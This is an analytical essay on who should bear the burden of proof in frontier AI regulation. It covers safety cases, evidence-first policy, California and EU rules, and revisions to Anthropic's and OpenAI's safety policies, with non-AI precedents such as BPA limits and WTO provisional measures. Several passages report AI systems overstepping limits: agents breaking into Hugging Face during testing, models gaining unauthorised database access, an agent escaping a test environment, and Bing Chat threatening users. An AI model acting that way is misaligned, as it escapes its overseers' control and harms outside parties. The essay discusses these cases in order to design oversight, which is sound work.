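India's 2020 lockdown may have done more harm than good. Wood and Wit cite a UNICEF estimate that containment measures led to about 150,000 extra deaths of children and 60,000 extra stillbirths there, while Indian estimates suggest the lockdown prevented 80,000 deaths. These estimates come from models, and the epidemic would have disrupted clinics even without a lockdown. Still, most people who died of COVID-19 were old, so the years of life lost to the lockdown could have far exceeded those it saved.

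Wiener also tested the common belief that Europe is more cautious than the United States. For *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), he and his colleagues randomly sampled 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly each side had regulated them since 1970. They found little difference on average, though Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, and the United States about fine particles in the air. From 1999 the United States also turned away blood donors who had spent six months or more in Britain during the years of mad cow disease, before anyone had shown that transfusions could spread the human form. British doctors later found a few patients infected this way, so the danger was real, but the rule also reduced the blood supply.

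A random sample avoids the problem of hand-picked cases. It measures how strict each government was, however, and not whether strictness was right.

### Recording decisions in advance

A better answer would require regulators to record their expectations before they know the outcome. For each decision, including decisions not to act, they would write down the probability that the danger is real, the harm they expect with and without the measure, and a date for checking these estimates. If they gave 100 suspected dangers a 20 per cent chance each, about 20 should turn out to be real. If 40 did, that would be far too many to blame on chance, and would show that the regulators had been underestimating danger.

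Someone would then have to follow up both the products that regulators banned and those they allowed. Funding studies of a random sample of each would prevent the gap in the example of 1,000 products. Countries that regulate the same risk differently, like those Wiener compared, could provide further evidence, because people in one country remain exposed to what another has banned.

Some forecasts can never be checked directly. Once a government has locked down, nobody can observe how many people would have died without the lockdown. But officials can still record smaller predictions that the decision depends on. In March 1976 the White House budget office asked how likely swine influenza was to return. The experts could have answered with a percentage and said how much they would lower it if no case had appeared outside Fort Dix by September. That would have given the government a reason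 to reconsider before vaccinations began.

The method would be slow for hazards like asbestos, where the illness takes 40 years to appear, so regulators would also need to predict earlier signs, such as the results of animal studies. An outside body should keep the records, because an agency that chose which of its own forecasts to follow up could leave out the embarrassing ones.

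## Who should have to prove that a frontier model is safe or dangerous

Recording forecasts would gradually show which mistakes regulators make, but somebody has to decide about the next AI model before those records exist. If its tests find nothing alarming, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof.

The model in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. If a test that would reveal the ability half the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 11 per cent. Suppose that whoever has the burden of proof must show a 95 per cent probability. The regulator can show only an 11 per cent probability of danger, and the developer only an 89 per cent probability of safety. Both fall short, so the model goes on sale if the regulator has the burden and stays in the laboratory if the developer has it.

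### Evidence before binding rules

Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the best-known case for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argue that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". They want researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm and measure how much it adds to the risk of each, then list the possible policies and work out which conditions each would suit.

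The second step matters because a rule adds little protection if people can do the same harm without AI. For example, blocking a model from giving a dangerous recipe won't do much to stop a novice who can already find it with a search engine.

The strongest reason for waiting is that early rules can target the wrong risks. Strict rules on model release, if written in 2024, would have missed the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), observes that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A poorly targeted law is also hard to correct once companies have organised their work around it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was hard to design the right policies, even where the will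 to act existed, while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take.

A duty that nobody can meet also amounts to a ban. If no existing test could raise the developer's figure from 89 per cent to 95, the model would stay in the laboratory however useful it was, even though it was probably harmless. Some sceptics also doubt the percentages. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because there are no past data to check them against.

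The evidence has changed since 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The bill would have required safety testing and annual outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. That should meet even a demanding standard of evidence for hacking. No comparable evidence exists for biological weapons, and a government that required it before acting would be waiting for an attack.

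### Making the developer argue for safety

The alternative is to treat a model as too dangerous until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe enough. Nuclear power and aviation companies already make such arguments, called safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that companies were following design rules without examining whether the whole system was safe.

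A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for an AI model:

| Part | In the sketch |
|---|---|
| Objective | The yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million |
| Argument | The model could not cause serious harm even if it tried |
| Evidence | Test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the model, forecasts of later improvements |
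| Scope | Public access through the company's servers, with monitoring, until the model improves by more than the case allows for |

The sketch allows for a year of improvement in tools and instructions. If they improve more than that, the developer has to make a new case.

A regulator would need to observe about 30 million years of use without a given harm to be 95 per cent confident that it occurs less than once in 10 million years, so observation alone cannot confirm that a model meets that target. The developer therefore has to build the argument from smaller claims, and doubts about those claims add up. If the case depends on five independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent. Each claim would need about a 99 per cent chance of being true for the whole case to reach 95 per cent.

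Developers are the obvious people to prove that a model is safe because they control the evidence. They decide who may use an unreleased model, which training records outsiders see and how much time testers get. A regulator who had to prove danger would depend on the company for most of the proof. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. A safety case also lets the developer choose methods that suit its model, which partly avoids the problem of rules that target the wrong things.

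Supporters of safety cases admit that the method has weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable models. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that engineers usually argue that a system is safe under specified conditions and for its intended use. Frontier models are not confined to such narrow conditions, and many of the worst fears about them concern deliberate misuse.

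Outsiders also need a way to check the argument. According to *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026), they currently can't confirm that the model a company tested is the one its customers use, or that the published record of a test is complete. Without such checks, a company that has the burden of proof also decides whether it has met that burden.

### When a high bar keeps the evidence away

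Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. The company that built a model holds much of the evidence about it and can choose what to publish. Lawmakers who want proof of harm before they pass any regulation cannot pass a law requiring the company to publish more, even though that law might supply the proof. American chemical law created a similar problem in 1976 by requiring some evidence of risk before the government could order tests.

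Casper and colleagues also think the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Its nine successful flights were weak evidence of safety, because they were consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per flight. Measurements of AI can mislead too. A review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected how capable it was.

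Their third complaint is about who asks for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such requests to delay regulation, and five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. That is a good reason to check who is producing the evidence, but it doesn't make the request wrong. For example, people who doubted that saccharin studies in rats applied to humans turned out to be right.

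Casper and colleagues propose a middle course. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may build or sell, from process rules, which require it to document its work or disclose information. Governments could adopt process rules now and use the results to decide on substantive ones. They describe 15 goals for rules that produce evidence, and conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more to pursue them.

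This position is closer to the Bommasani article's than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policy, and they too call for incident reporting, testing and monitoring, but they don't specify what role regulators should play. The two groups therefore differ mainly over whether the law should compel companies to produce the evidence, and Casper and colleagues have the stronger case. A duty to report is a small burden compared with a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it, and companies have not always reported bad news voluntarily.

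### Whether disclosure prevents harm

A report does not stop an attack, however. The value of a reporting rule depends on what somebody does with the report.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a restriction costing $200 million would prevent all of it. The restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 20 per cent, so the government does not impose it. Now suppose a reporting rule has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger if it is real. The government then has a 5 per cent chance of learning of a real danger and saving $800 million by acting, so the rule is worth $40 million on average. If half the harm happens before lawmakers respond, the rule's value falls to $15 million. If nobody has the power to restrict the model, the rule is valuable only if it helps potential victims protect themselves.

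Recent experience supports this criticism. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety policies since January 2026, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face during a test that summer. The law gave no one the power to stop the test beforehand. Amodei wrote in June that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", although they had seemed to be all that was possible.

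Turning new evidence into a rule can also take a long time. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and that acting faster generally requires a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or emergency powers. Moses also thinks that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats. If so, a law that relies on these reports will produce evidence that comes late and understates the risk.

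Casper and colleagues' middle course can still work despite this objection if a regulator can act before the evidence arrives. A law could, for example, let an agency delay a release when a required report is missing or an auditor finds a serious fault in it. The law would not require the agency to prove that the model was dangerous or the developer to prove that it was safe in every respect.

### Where the burden lies now

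No American or European rule yet requires a developer to convince an independent reviewer before it may release a model. The main rules and promises differ in what they ask of the company:

| | What the company supplies | If tests are inconclusive | State of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety policy, reports on new models and reports of critical incidents | It may release the model if its own policy allows | In force since January 2026 |
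| EU code of practice | Before release, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable | It must justify going ahead, by criteria it sets itself | Duties began in 2025, and fines became possible only in August 2026 |
| United States government reviews | Whatever access it agrees to give | It may release the model | In use, but voluntary |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer policy. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law before it passed. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

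California has started to add outside checks, but most are not yet in use. Under SB 813, developers may hire government-approved auditors, and a court may consider the audit if someone later sues over harm. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving these auditors. Another law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to be audited.

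In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend how California might require independent verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November. Newsom's position has changed considerably since the 2024 veto, but developers have no new duties until these recommendations become law. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers in many other places also want mandatory audits and are still learning about their pitfalls.

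The EU comes closest to putting the burden on developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

The clearest results so far are documents that companies have written about themselves. OpenAI's document, published in May, covers models it has released, but covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. The code will not have shifted the burden of proof in practice until the Commission rejects a weak report and the company has to change its plans.

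The US federal government relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let a federal institute test major models before release, and OpenAI arranged for government agencies to test Astra in August 2026. These tests give officials evidence they would otherwise lack, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of it as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make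 the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### What the companies proposed in autumn 2026

Developers have begun to accept more of the burden of proof, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Full safety cases are a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines help fill the gap in OpenAI's development rules that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

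*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes OpenAI's internal checks on training. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. The research head, the safety head and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If each of the three reviewers had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. But they work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may well miss the same flaws.

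Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea to the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show what a model can do or whether people can monitor it, and OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring.

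OpenAI's proposal leaves out the details needed to enforce a burden of proof. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is an overstatement, because OpenAI has publicly accepted that developers should demonstrate safety before going further. But unless someone else judges that demonstration, a company can always decide that it has passed.

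Amodei published a proposal the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation based on five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- they must test the models and have them audited
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies
- speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- government and industry must control the pace of progress at the frontier.

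Under the first three, developers would produce evidence and outsiders would check it, but the speed limits apply whether or not anyone has evidence about a particular model. According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed in the essay. For a company that finishes a model every four months, 14 days is about 12 per cent of the cycle and 60 days is half. Such a delay gives people time to collect evidence before the model influences its successor, but it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones.

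Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though President Trump may resist.

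Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from rules modelled on what they already do, because competitors would have to change more to comply. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI already publishes its perplexity scores. Safety cases would also burden small companies more, since a case costing $20 million would take 2 per cent of $1 billion in revenue but 40 per cent of $50 million.

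OpenAI fairly replies that a cautious company loses ground if its competitors need not be cautious. After an agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. It would also protect the leading companies' position, so legislators should take the companies' evidence seriously but let someone else write the standard. They should be equally cautious about opponents of regulation who invest in AI companies, and about the Carnegie report, two of whose contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

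### Safety cases without reliable tests

Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) objects to safety cases from the opposite side to the evidence-first camp in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover wants AI development to slow down and fears that safety cases would not slow it. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could then carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

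Westover also argues that controls on release come too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never released. OpenAI's training guidelines partly address this by asking for the safety argument earlier, but they don't solve the problem of weak evidence. As a stopgap, Westover would accept a fixed rule, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. An official could enforce the ban without judging a safety argument, though it would need much more political support than a reporting duty.

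Under a version of Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, a developer would have to submit results from a set list of tests before releasing a model or continuing to train it, as a chemical maker submits a 28-day rat study. The missing tests would limit this approach too, because no agreed test can yet show that a frontier model is not hiding an ability, that it could not help experts create a new weapon, or that its safeguards will hold against determined attackers.

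A required list would still be useful for the tests that exist, such as attacks on simulated networks. It would also reduce the incentive Westover describes for companies to avoid running models on tasks that might reveal bad behaviour, because a bad result could stop a release. If the law names the test and an outside evaluator runs it, a developer can't avoid a bad result by choosing not to test.

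## How thresholds are revised

A test written into law today may be too easy for next year's models, so any threshold will eventually need revising. A regulator or company may revise one because it has learned something, or because complying with the old one has become too expensive. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies, because the official explanation may be the same in both cases.

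A higher cost sometimes justifies raising a threshold. In the earlier break-even example, a $1 million measure was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above 2.5 per cent. If the measure turns out to cost society $4 million, the threshold should rise to 10 per cent. But if $3 million of that is sales that a firm loses to a competitor with a safe product, the competitor gains what the firm loses. The cost to society is still $1 million, and the threshold should stay at 2.5 per cent. A firm revising its own threshold would count the full $4 million, so it could reason honestly and still set the threshold too high, at 10 per cent.

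### Provisional measures

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. It generally requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for such rules. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a measure provisionally, based on the pertinent information it has. The government must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

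Trade judges have enforced the duties to seek missing evidence and to review provisional rules within a reasonable time. Japan required exporters to test its fumigation treatment separately on each variety of fruit, in case it killed fewer pests on some varieties than on others. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Article 5.7 did not protect this requirement, because Japan had fulfilled neither duty. In 2003 Japan lost another case, over a bacterial disease of apple trees. The judges held that Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, not merely because some uncertainty remains, and scientists had studied this disease long enough to provide sufficient evidence.

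New findings can also reopen a question that seemed settled. In a 2008 dispute about hormones in beef, a panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before a government could treat the old evidence as insufficient. The WTO's Appellate Body found this test too inflexible and said governments need not wait until new research overturns what scientists believed.

The weakness of Article 5.7 is that it sets no fixed deadline, and a provisional measure may go unchallenged unless a trading partner complains. The European Union made its ban on five of the beef hormones provisional in 2003, and the ban was still in force twenty years later.

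### Planned adaptation

A government can build revision into a rule from the start. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that both revise their rules when relevant knowledge appears and work to produce that knowledge. They searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for examples and found only a handful.

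Revisions are rare because reopening a rule takes staff away from other work and invites new lawsuits, and companies that have already paid to comply may prefer the rule they know. Most laws also leave the timing to officials. British ministers, for example, can add animals to the sentience law but have no duty to review new evidence by a set date. Governments wrote the 2024 health amendments after COVID-19 had exposed the gaps.

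American limits on fine particles in the air are a good example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. When the agency set its first limit for fine particles in 1997, it relied heavily on two long-term studies of large groups of people. Industry disputed the studies, and Congress paid for a research programme and had the National Research Council oversee its priorities. The Health Effects Institute, which the agency and car makers fund jointly, reanalysed the two studies and broadly confirmed their findings in 2000.

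Scheduled reviews require officials to re-examine the evidence, but officials can still disagree about what to do with it. The US Environmental Protection Agency must review its limit for fine particles in air every five years, though it has often missed the deadline. It lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. In 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

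### Bisphenol A: a limit 20,000 times lower

In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A (BPA) by a factor of 20,000. A tolerable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Manufacturers use BPA in some plastics and in the coatings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food.

EFSA had called its previous limit, from 2015, temporary, because a large American study was still under way. It then published a protocol for judging new studies, after public consultation, before it began the assessment. More than 800 studies had appeared since January 2013. The two limits came from different effects in mice:

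| Per kilogram of body weight a day | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in mice | Heavier kidneys | More of a type of immune cell called Th17 |
| Dose in mice | 8,960 micrograms | 0.53 micrograms |
| Equivalent dose in people | 609 micrograms | 0.0082 micrograms |
| Safety factor | 150 | 50 |
| Tolerable intake, rounded | 4 micrograms | 0.0002 micrograms |

The dose in mice is a cautious estimate of the amount of BPA that changes the measured effect by a set percentage, which was 10 per cent for kidney weight and 40 per cent for the immune cells. This dose fell by a factor of about 17,000, which accounts for most of the cut in the limit. EFSA also used a stricter conversion from mice to people, which lowered the limit by a further factor of about four. The safety factor fell from 150 to 50, which raised the limit by a factor of three. Together, these changes lower the limit by a factor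 of about 25,000 before rounding.

The 2023 safety factor includes an extra factor of two for effects that EFSA might have missed. EFSA's experts estimated a 57 to 73 per cent probability that some other kind of harm begins at an even lower dose.

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency both objected to EFSA's limit for BPA, which was based on an increase in Th17 cells in mice. These cells play a part in inflammation and autoimmune disease, but nobody had shown that the increase makes mice or people ill. The two agencies did not think that an early change that may or may not lead to disease could support a limit. EFSA considered it a reasonable warning of harm, given other evidence about BPA and the immune system. The German institute calculated its own limit from damage to sperm production in rodents and arrived at 0.2 micrograms, which is 20 times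 lower than the 2015 limit but 1,000 times higher than EFSA's.

The choice between the two figures affects what governments should do. By EFSA's 2015 estimates, the average woman of childbearing age took in about 0.13 micrograms per kilogram a day from food, and the most exposed toddlers about 0.86. The first intake is hundreds of times EFSA's new limit, and the second is thousands of times the limit. By the German figure, the average woman is safe and the most exposed toddlers take in about four times the safe amount, which might justify narrower controls. The European Commission followed EFSA and, in December 2024, banned BPA in food packaging and other materials that touch food. The ban took effect for most products in July 2026.

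EFSA may have drawn too strong a conclusion from one immune effect, but it was clearly responding to evidence. It had no financial stake in the stricter limit. It also published a draft in 2021 with a limit five times lower, and raised it after receiving comments. EU law requires agencies that disagree on such questions to try to resolve the difference or explain it in a joint document, so outsiders can see where the three bodies disagree.

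### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

AI companies revise their thresholds much more often. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023 and was on its ninth by July 2026:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Sets escalating AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards, and implies a pause if the safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model is well short of each threshold |
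| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two and drops a promise to define tests for the next level early |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrows which insiders the ASL-3 security standard must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removes the implied pause, separates company plans from industry recommendations and redefines the research threshold |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold, revises the one for novel weapons and lets the company's trustees request outside reviews |
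| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold again |

Some of these changes seem to reflect lessons from experience. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It moved full testing from every three months to every six because the shorter interval had rushed the work. The original policy also required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not require those safeguards and should instead lead to further testing.

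Other changes came at convenient moments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the history of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger at this level comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when it was not about to become subject to the standard.

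The research threshold changed most. Until February 2026, the lower of its two levels was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached that level, the company had to present an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the level and the obligation in version 3.0.

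Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not simply avoided the work. But the new threshold was much higher. To meet it, AI had to compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic explained that "progress" meant progress in what AI can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

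The July change took effect a week before the date the company's August risk report applies to, so it was the narrower threshold that METR thought the July models might already have crossed. The change did not exempt Anthropic for long, since the declaration followed in November.

### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

The largest change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was that it dropped the implied commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change.

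It relied mainly on its argument about less careful competitors, and added that a company which stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose four similar companies would each lose $1 million by pausing, and the possible harm is a loss of $50 million. If one company pauses alone, the others soon build the same model, so the pause prevents only 5 per cent of the loss and is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 40 per cent. If all four pause, they lose $4 million in total but prevent 80 per cent of the loss, so the threshold falls to 10 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, all four should therefore pause together, even though none of them would pause alone.

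Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument supports a change of policy, but it supports regulation more strongly. It also depends on a guess about competitors that each company has an interest in making, and every other company could make the same argument about Anthropic.

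The second reason was that the tests had become ambiguous. Anthropic also found that a fixed list of controls for future levels was too rigid. It now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

The third was that the old policy gave companies a reason to interpret ambiguous test results as showing that a threshold had not been met, because declaring it met led to a pause or very expensive safeguards. The November declaration is some evidence for this argument, because Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold once doing so no longer had major consequences for the company. However, a threshold protects people less if declaring it met has no consequences.

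Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. The company concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether either situation applies. Without evidence about competitors, neither promise requires a delay.

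### The case for and against the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2023 this exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version broadened it.

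Their main argument for the change is that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have paused as promised, but it believed it would then have lost the ability to do safety research. Or it could have used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They argue that saying openly that it would not pause alone was more honest. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, along with risk reports that cover some unreleased models.

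They also see several costs:

- Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because the promise had raised the damage to its reputation from doing so.
- A pause would have told the world that the danger was serious, which a report that admits high risk and goes ahead anyway would not.
- Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.
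- Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They add that a company which blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation. Amodei's November call for legislation partly answers this.

People who had relied on the promise were less forgiving. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly presented the policy as a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises the question of how much Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its promises. This complaint is separate from whether the new policy is better, because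 a company that had recruited staff or calmed legislators with a promise would owe them something when it withdrew the promise, even for good reasons.

The replacement measures have worked fairly well so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and Anthropic judged on 6 October that it had met this goal, almost three months early. This was the company's own assessment, whereas its risk reports have faced tougher scrutiny, including METR's criticism of the February report.

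### OpenAI's clause on competitors and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk in four categories. In April 2025 it reduced the levels to High and Critical and stopped tracking persuasion, one of the original categories, under the framework.

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are better than a vague right to respond to competition, because OpenAI wrote them before it needed them. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An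 internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the decisions.

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning signs about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company believes the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

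OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December. On 1 September it still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical. It has since issued its guidelines on training and, on 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers its safeguards from research to release. These documents describe stricter practice than the framework requires. Until OpenAI adds the stricter practice to the framework, it can relax much of that practice without revising the policy that its board committee oversees.

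It is also unclear who will do the rewriting. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for preparedness in July, but the company disputes this.

### Telling learning from retreat

Four questions help to show whether a revision follows the evidence. Did new evidence prompt it? Did the decision come before anyone reached the threshold? Did those responsible explain it in public? Did someone without a stake review it? The revisions above give mixed answers:

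| Revision | New evidence? | Decided in time? | Explained? | Independent review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA on BPA, 2023 | Yes, over 800 studies | Yes, method fixed in advance | Yes, with a draft for comment | Yes, and two agencies disagreed |
| Anthropic on insiders, May 2025 | A new argument, but no new data cited | Only just, by eight days | Briefly | None reported |
| Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | Partly: experience with the policy and competitors' conduct | By its own account, though it could barely rule out the old research threshold | Yes, at length | Only after publication |
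| Anthropic's research threshold, July 2026 | Partly: problems with the definition | Uncertain, since its models may already have crossed it | Yes | Only after publication |
| OpenAI's planned rewrite, August 2026 | Yes, the break-in and Astra's scores | No, it followed the break-in | The reasons, but no new text yet | Not yet, though it plans to involve outsiders |

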